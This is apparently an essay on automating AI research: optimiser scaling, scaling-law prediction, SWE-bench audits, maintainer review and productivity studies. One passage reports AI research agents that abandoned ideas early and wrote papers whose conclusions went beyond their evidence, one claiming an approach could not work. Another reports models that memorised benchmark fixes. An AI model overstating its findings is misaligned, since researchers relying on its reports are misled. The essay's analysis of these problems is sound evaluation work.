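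Most importantly, the speedrun doesn't test whether a change works at larger scale. A record shows that a change helps a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, but an AI company wants to know whether it will help one thousands of times larger. Muon, an optimiser that became known through the speedrun in 2024, is a good test of whether such gains carry over, because researchers have since tried it on larger models.

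### Whether small-scale gains last

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared Muon and nine other optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice for language models. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and calculated how much training text AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. They then divided that amount by the amount the other optimiser used to get the speed-up.

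Many earlier papers had claimed that their optimisers were about twice as fast as AdamW. When AdamW was well tuned, the best optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Much of the difference came from weak baselines in the earlier papers. In one widely copied recipe, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Even the 1.1-fold speedup may have little practical value. It is measured in training text, and Muon and similar optimisers can need up to 10% more computation per step, which would cancel most of the saving in time. The largest Muon model also did no better than the AdamW model on ten standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98% against 67.15%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model of that size.

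The best optimiser depends on the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. Muon was best when text was limited, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it when there was much more text per parameter. Rankings could also change in the middle of a run, so a loop that stops runs early to save money may keep the wrong optimiser.

A more optimistic reading is that poor settings could explain some of Muon's decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the right rules for adjusting settings as a model grows are crucial to keeping the benefit of optimisers like Muon. It cites one study in which Muon stayed about twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues did adjust the settings for their largest models, using a formula fitted to the smaller ones. They checked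 the formula's prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and found it almost exactly right, but they do not describe a similar check for Muon. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large language model, evidently thought a variant of Muon worth using.

#### Gains that grow with scale

A small test can also undervalue an idea. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. They measured the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to match an old one. The Transformer's gain was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, the gain from switching to an early form of Transformer would be 352.

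None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, so the last figure depends on the curves keeping their shape over an enormous range. The direction is easier to believe than the exact number. A researcher running a small test here would have picked the right design, but would have had little idea how important that choice was.

The same pattern may explain a large part of the field's progress. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that factor came from the Transformer and a correction to the scaling laws, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale. They estimate that all the improvements available to someone training small models raised efficiency by less than a factor of 100.

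The same experiments partly support Greenblatt's claim that innovations add up. Together, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain of 7.9, more than any single change achieved. A company that measured each change separately and multiplied the gains would have expected 21.7, nearly three times as much. An outer loop like autoresearch partly avoids this mistake because it tests each change on top of those it has already kept.

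A poorly chosen baseline can make a loop appear to improve when it has found nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of larger and larger models that all use one fixed design. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get larger. With an ordinary Transformer as the baseline, the efficiency gain stays twofold at every size, so there is no growth.

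*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns the dependence on scale into a simple model. Economists usually write AI capability as C = A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training, so that better algorithms always help. In the extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) · T

better algorithms help only up to the point where A equals T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it to 200 adds nothing until the developer has more computing power. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models precisely because they expected to train large models. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for a different kind of improvement and find it.

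### Predicting a large run from small ones

To predict whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a larger one, AI companies train models with the old and new recipes at several sizes, fit a curve to each recipe's results, and compare the curves at the size they intend to build. This extrapolation is a kind of verifier, because it gives a predicted score for a large run before the run takes place.

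Suppose a developer wants to compare two recipes for the model behind the coding assistant. Let C be the computation in a run, as a multiple of the smallest test run. The part of the loss that training can remove is

- current recipe: 1.00 · C^(−0.093)
- new recipe: 1.05 · C^(−0.100)

The numbers are invented, although 0.093 is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers. In the smallest run, the new recipe's loss is 5% higher than the current recipe's, so a loop that tested only at that size would reject it. The curves cross when C is just over 1,000. With a million times the computation of the smallest run, the new recipe's loss is about 5% lower, and the current recipe would need about 1.7 times as much computation to match it.

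To predict this, the developer has to notice that the new recipe gains about 1.6% on the old one with every tenfold increase in computation. Random variation between runs can easily hide a trend that small. Repeating the runs would reduce the variation, but it wouldn't show whether the curves continue the same way beyond the largest run.

Results from small training runs sometimes don't hold for larger ones, and scaling laws themselves are the best-known case. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from fairly small runs that developers should spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. Under their law, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only about 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times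 each for the same increase in computation. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of every run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two laws perform about equally well in the range Kaplan's group tested. At 2023 computing budgets, a developer following the older law would have needed 3.7 times as much computation for the same result. This supports Patel's choice of example. A scaling law may take minutes to explain, as Greenblatt says, but the first influential one was wrong in a way that mattered mainly for larger models.

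#### Why large runs are the hardest to score

When Patel asked for the least verifiable part of AI R&D, Greenblatt named "making calls on large experiments". A company can afford only a few training runs near the size of its best models, and each one combines many decisions about data, architecture and settings. If the model disappoints, it is hard to tell which decision caused the problem. Greenblatt cited GPT-4.5 as a big run that OpenAI's own staff found underwhelming. Patel added that such failures are rumoured to come from bugs that are very hard to find.

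The small number of large runs also limits the use of extrapolation as a verifier. A developer can learn how far to trust the predictions only by comparing them with the results of large runs. After three or four such comparisons, the developer still knows little about how often the method fails, particularly if the next run uses a new architecture.

Greenblatt expects AI systems to help by developing better ways to predict the results of large runs. Companies could also train smaller flagship models. Each run would produce a weaker model, but companies could make more attempts and get more frequent feedback on how to build the next one. He thinks they already do this to some extent, and sees the modest rise in the price of using top models since GPT-4 as a sign of it.

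### Faster code and rejected papers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Progress has been very fast on engineering that can be scored automatically. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times, according to Anthropic's posts, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces.

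Audience Intelligence calls the task original research, which seems too generous. The model is given the goal, the code and the measure of success, and has to make working code faster. The speed-up also depends on how slow the code was at the start, and the human figure is what someone can do in about a day, so it isn't a limit on what people could achieve. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative, since both were given the same test.

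Kirgis and colleagues studied research that is hard to score automatically. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, an AI agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how language models adopt personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the character of the data given to a tabular model has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 to spend on the language model, GPU credits, its own computer and web access.

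The agents did all the engineering except for fixing a bug in the agent program, which the researchers had to do. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented machines. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and thought the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

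Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early approaches, but gave up on them too quickly. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial tests, and wrote a paper claiming that the approach could not work. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

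#### How much two papers can show

Kirgis and colleagues did only five runs. Two were pilots with the model's reasoning turned off, two were the main runs, and one repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it did find real data to work with.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. They had already chosen their own way of answering the questions, and had spent far more time and computing power on them than the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These are good reasons not to read the result as a general limit on AI agents, but they don't fully account for the rejections, since the graders' complaints were mainly about judgement and the agents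 had left much of their budget unused.

The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 as a research agent because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models and more papers. No other group appears to have published a replication.

They also admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined metric. Greenblatt and Patel disagree about much the same question. If most progress comes from a long series of measurable improvements, agents that fail to write a good conference paper could still speed it up considerably.

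### Which stages have a usable score

Implementation can be scored automatically better than any other stage of AI research. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and its running time is easy to measure. Greenblatt suggests extending automatic scoring to harder cases by planting a subtle bug in a training recipe and rewarding an AI system for finding it. The score is reliable because the developer knows where the bug is. Real bugs may be harder to score this way, since some appear only when thousands of chips are working together.

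Tuning also has a usable score, at least for small models. Extrapolating to somewhat larger models can work too. Wen and colleagues used a formula to predict AdamW's best settings for 1.2 billion parameters from runs of up to about half a billion. That is a much smaller step than going from the speedrun to a frontier model.

Interpretation, or deciding what a result shows and what to do about it, can be scored only partially. Anthropic has tried to score it using sessions in which a human researcher took a wrong turn. Claude is shown the session up to that point and asked for the next step. According to the posts that PulseAugur reproduces, Mythos Preview improved on the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 22% for the models of 2024. The trend is interesting, but the human choices in this test are easy to improve on because all of them are known mistakes. A fairer test would include sessions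 in which the researcher chose well.

AI reviewers might also be able to score research. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting some early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate while being useless for selection.

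The choice of research question has no comparable score. Peer review comes closest, but it is slow and noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. An AI system could write and submit hundreds of papers and keep those that were accepted, which would reward luck as well as quality. Reviewers also judge finished papers, so they say little about whether another question would have been a better use of time.

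Kirgis and colleagues tried a small version of an outer loop without a good score. They gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from their failed pilots and asked it to improve the agents' harness. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. In AIDE², a program would have tested such a rewrite and probably rejected it within hours. For Kirgis and colleagues, the nearest equivalent was another week-long run followed by an expert's review.

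Developers make decisions about large runs from predictions and see the results afterwards. Greenblatt suggests turning successful experiments into new training tasks. This would give AI systems examples of good decisions from real research, but only as fast as companies finished their experiments. It would also miss good ideas that looked poor in small tests, because nobody would have tried them at full size.

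## Benchmark gains compared with economic usefulness

People who pay for an AI system mostly want it for jobs other than AI research. If the coding assistant's score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 60% to 80%, its customers can't tell from the score alone how much more of their own work it can do.

### What a benchmark holds fixed

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each SWE-bench task gives the model a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the repair. People have already done part of the job by deciding that the problem is worth fixing, putting the relevant code in one place and writing tests that define success. The model submits a single patch, and a program checks that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works. Nobody has to read the patch, so its score doesn't depend on how long it takes to understand.

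A clear specification helps AI systems a great deal. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can't see the original code, but it can run the original program any number of times and compare the outputs. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark at Epoch AI, says the best systems have rebuilt a text converter that originally had about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses very roughly that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same. Customers can rarely specify a job so exactly, and a customer who already had a working copy of the software would have little need to order it.

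### A definition of economic usefulness

To measure economic usefulness, the value a system adds after all the costs of using it, a company has to compare the work with what would have happened without the system. Let V be the most that the recipient would pay for the finished work, and C the full cost of producing it, including computing, people's time and later repairs. If the subscript 1 marks work done with the system and 0 marks work done without it, then

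usefulness = (V₁ − C₁) − (V₀ − C₀)

A company could estimate this by randomly choosing which jobs its staff do with the assistant and tracking all the jobs for a year or two. The costs would be fairly easy to record, but the value would be harder to measure because customers buy a whole product and seldom put a price on one repair.

Whether the assistant is worth using can depend on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a developer who earns $50 an hour needs four hours to make a repair by hand, at a cost of $200. Trying the assistant first costs $60, made up of $10 for computing and $50 for the hour the developer spends describing the problem and checking the patch. If the patch is good enough, the developer saves the $200. Otherwise, the developer still has to make the repair by hand. When a share p of patches is good enough, the average gain is $200p − $60. That is $140 if every patch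 is acceptable and $40 if half are, so halving the acceptance rate removes more than two-thirds of the benefit. If describing and checking took two hours, the developer would lose money on average at a 50% acceptance rate.

Companies usually measure something simpler than economic usefulness, such as revenue or time saved. Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be far less than the work is worth to them, or more if they subscribed hoping the product would be useful. Time saved doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing, and it depends heavily on the setting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it.

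Counts of output have that weakness too, and they give a trivial change the same weight as a valuable one. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. That is a much weaker claim than an eightfold gain in productivity, though the gain would still be large.

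### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The assistant's developer first needs to know whether the benchmark score is right. In the six months before February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

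They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

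The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model had struggled with. Even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated between 5% and 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could solve the 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

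OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, although the problem description did not.

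Overly strict tests lower the score and contamination raises it, but the two errors don't cancel out. A test that rejects every correct repair except the original will still accept the answer of a model that has memorised the original. An outer loop that selected on this score would therefore favour models that had memorised old repairs, however often it repeated the test.

### Showing the patches to maintainers

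Even a sound test leaves out much of what maintainers look for. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. In its study, five models released between 2024 and 2025 had attempted the same 95 tasks, drawn from three of the benchmark's twelve software projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor remaining problems. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scored 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below benchmark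 scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7 points).

Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark can't detect. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

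The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on only one of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could reject a correct repair, while METR examined whether they had wrongly rejected any of these patches. Most of the failed patches from these older models may have been wrong.

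Unlike in normal reviewing, the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, is about a year old, and current models may do better.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

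Even if maintainers rejected half of an assistant's patches, a company might still gain from using it, because developers could correct the patches before submitting them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer. He and colleagues studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

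Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but part of that rise could have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

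When a company announces a target like this, Goodhart's law is a concern, because engineers could meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests for new features, and especially for bug fixes, grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers say that none of their checks shows how valuable the added code is.

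What changed most was the review that a pull request received before it was merged:

| Share of pull requests with | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. At the start of the study, a colleague had usually looked at code before it was merged. By the end, this happened less often, although the company still counted merges in the same way. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written code was no more likely to need a quick repair. These results are reassuring about sudden failures, but they wouldn't show whether code was slowly becoming harder to maintain.

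Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still far less than the developer's wages. Reviewers' time was the scarce resource. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The company had no limit on its tool budget and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

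### From code to releases and downloads

A pull request is only part of a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through later stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same period might have been using AI privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

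| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding the three tools together gives the study's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because autonomous agents can't publish a release and so count only towards the commits. Without them, commits rise by about 140%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

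Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the two have to be combined in fixed proportions. Their estimate is 0.25, with a weight of about 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. A standard production function with these values is

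Y = (0.75 · X⁻³ + 0.25 · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the output of the earlier stage, H is human effort and Y is the result, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Autocomplete raised the lines of code by 228%, so X is 3.28. If human effort stays the same, Y is about 1.54, a 54% rise, which is close to the 51% rise in the number of files changed. If X grew without limit, Y would never exceed 1.59, and the next stage's output would never exceed 1.32. An outer loop that improved only code-writing would therefore soon stop adding to the number of releases, even if its score for code were perfect.

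The model is highly simplified, and Demirer and colleagues fitted it only to autocomplete. Interactive agents did better than it predicts on files, commits and pull requests, probably because they also help with later stages, which raises the limit.

The final step from benchmark gains to economic usefulness is for people to use the software. In Apple's app store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New releases also increased in Google's app store and among Chrome extensions. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new releases during their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

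The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Downloads and ratings are rough measures of value, since a niche app can be worth a lot to a few people. The store data leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which may be most of what the coding assistant's customers produce.

### Tests that use paid work

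Researchers can test AI systems on work that people are paid to do, instead of inferring usefulness from code. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts from different professions write the tasks privately, which makes contamination less likely. Trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. According to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, the system receives the documents it needs, can search the web and usually returns a single document.

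The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, uses freelance jobs from the website Upwork. Most of the jobs involve images or other media. Graders see the customer's instructions, the work that the customer accepted from a person, and the AI system's attempt, then decide whether the attempt would probably have satisfied the customer. The index is closer to the market than GDPval because a real customer chose the job and accepted the human version, but graders still have to guess what the customer would think of the AI version.

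Burnham describes GDPval as close to saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores leave little room for improvement, and the Remote Labor Index as nowhere near saturated. He mentions a test case in which a system asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. Because failures like this are easy to spot, the graders haven't had to make many fine judgements so far, but grading will become harder as the systems improve.

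Both tests leave out the work around the task. An employee who writes a report may also have to find out which report the client needs, get the figures from another department, and revise the text after a meeting. Someone also has to answer for any mistakes. Neither test subtracts the reviewer's time from the value of the result, though a customer would have to. Florian Brand, who worked with Burnham on a review of such benchmarks, compares their tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature. AI systems that can do such tasks have changed how programmers spend their day but haven't replaced them, and he expects something similar in other office jobs.

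Human grading also makes these tests hard to use in an outer loop, because scoring a hundred candidate versions on a hundred tasks would take 10,000 judgements. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, instead has a language model apply detailed rubrics, but a loop that used it would be open to the problems of learned judges.

### Why usefulness might lag behind the score

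A rising score might bring little economic benefit because the score is wrong, because it is right but covers only a small part of the job, or because people need more time to adopt the system and adjust their work to it. The developer of the coding assistant would need to know the cause to decide whether to repair the test, score or automate more of the job, or wait.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark score is wrong by having independent experts grade the same work. Both OpenAI's audit and METR's study found errors this way. But wrong benchmark scores can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases, because Demirer and colleagues counted both directly and used no benchmark.

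If the score covers only part of the job, gains should shrink at the stages the tool doesn't help with, and grow when a new tool takes over some of those stages. Both happened on GitHub. Autocomplete, which only helps write code, raised pull requests by 11%, while autonomous agents, which can create the pull requests themselves, raised them by 72%. The overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study also fit this explanation.

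Slow adoption limits the effect on the economy as a whole. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimates that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. However, Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who had already adopted AI, so the shortfall in releases among them needs another explanation. These developers may still have been learning to use the tools, or working on software that wasn't ready for release.

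The evidence on whether people gain more from AI with practice is mixed. At He and colleagues' company, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months with AI and 1.99 times after nine, but the models also improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate that improvement from learning. When they tested for a release effect in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those for the real releases. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain levelled off under the first two models and rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, did not benefit more over time. These patterns suggest that better models mattered more than practice.

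A large company could test this by giving teams the assistant at different, randomly chosen times and keeping the model the same for a year. If the benefit kept growing, the teams were probably still learning. If it stayed flat until the company hired more reviewers, the assistant had been helping with too small a part of the job. The evidence from software so far favours the second explanation, and faulty scores add to the problem on SWE-bench.

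### Progress on work that is hard to score

Higher scores can still reflect useful progress. Reed cites the maintainer study to argue that benchmark gains won't generalise, and writes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising merge rates. But the rate of both passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers rose considerably between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimates that acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but calls the evidence for this weak. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

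The best evidence for the optimists comes from the same study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, but METR found that its code quality had improved. The benchmark doesn't score code quality, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of that progress.

Burnham says that, outside programming, AI systems have become much better over the past year at writing expert reports that would take him less than a day. This fits the high scores on GDPval, which people grade. He also finds coding agents useful for many tasks that don't closely resemble the published benchmarks. Adamczewski is more cautious, and says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer half the questions on GPQA, a difficult science test, he would have expected much larger economic effects than followed.

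These improvements don't necessarily show transfer from scored tasks. Burnham points out that AI companies may be training their models on many more kinds of work than outsiders can see. If so, a model could have learned to write good reports from people who graded reports, with little help from its success at maths or coding. He suggests keeping two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of routine office work and one of new video games, and watching whether their scores rise together. Even then, a company might by chance have bought training tasks that resembled one of them.

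## Feedback from real use

A company can also judge an AI system by releasing it and watching what customers do. Real use includes work that no benchmark covers, but the results come slowly and depend on having customers. Reed and Greenblatt disagree about how much of this feedback a self-improving system would need.

### Reed's argument

In his May 2026 essay, Reed accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research. He doubts that this would quickly make them superhuman at other work. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

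1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because in most cases the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply them either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. Both are slow and expensive.

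The second premise can be true even though companies train their models on much of the internet, because the internet mostly contains descriptions of work, such as advice and commentary, and few records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in that position today. For instance, a model can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion and still play it badly.

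Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. First, AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was accurate. Second, people in a market reveal what they want only by choosing, so there are no choices to copy before a product is on sale. He credits the second idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and admits it is more speculative. It seems to rule out a perfect simulation of customers, but a rough one might be enough for practice. People who launch new products don't know what customers will choose either, and some are still much better at launching them than others.

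### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agrees that a system needs experience of a job but thinks it could get most of it after starting. He told Dwarkesh Patel that developers could train a system in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out its situation, manage limited resources and learn quickly from mistakes. If they then put it to work at the chipmaker TSMC, he said, it would learn the job there, much as a capable new employee does.

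His evidence is how AI systems handle unfamiliar software. He estimates that in an hour a current system can understand a large code base about as well as a person could in a few weeks, while models from a year or two ago could match about a day of a person's work. Neither comes close to someone who has worked on the code for two years. These are his impressions, and they come from the field where models have had the most practice, so they only weakly support his prediction about chip factories.

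Patel objected that very long tasks, such as running a business or negotiating a trade deal, are hard to reproduce in a container, so a system building its successor would struggle to tell whether the successor was better at them. Greenblatt answered that some real-world checks would help. Developers could try a new system for a few days in very different settings and see whether it had improved at tasks unlike those in its training. If it had, they might reasonably expect improvement at longer tasks too. His fallback argument is that AI systems could transform the world through research on chips, robots and AI alone, even if they were poor at politics.

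Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a similar debate between Reed and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought. Davidson points out that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what the driverless-car company Waymo needed. If automated researchers found a learning method that efficient, a small sample of human-made tasks might be enough to confirm that it worked. Reed expects gathering the data to take much longer. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects that it would take months to record enough to start training, and that the first attempt would fail. He also asks how researchers in a data centre could choose between two learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

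Their factual disagreement is over how much practice a broadly trained system needs in a field absent from its training. If it needs something like 20 hours, deployment would hardly delay progress. If every field needs months of recordings from thousands of people, Reed is right about the pace. An AI company could test this by leaving a whole occupation out of a model's training, putting the model to work in that occupation, and plotting its performance against its hours of experience. Outsiders can't run the test properly because they don't know what the training included.

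### Turning use into a score

Customers produce several kinds of feedback. They rate answers, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They accept or reject a coding assistant's edits, and later keep or delete the ones they accepted. They continue to use the product or stop (*retention*), and they pay for it or cancel. To compare two versions of a system on any of these measures, a company can run an *A/B test*, which assigns users to the versions at random.

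The fastest of these signals are also the easiest to misread, since a programmer can accept an edit without looking at it. Retention is closer to what the company wants but changes slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. When a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. Companies usually review their long-term business results every quarter or year.

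### Online training at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models on its customers' behaviour. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

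0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

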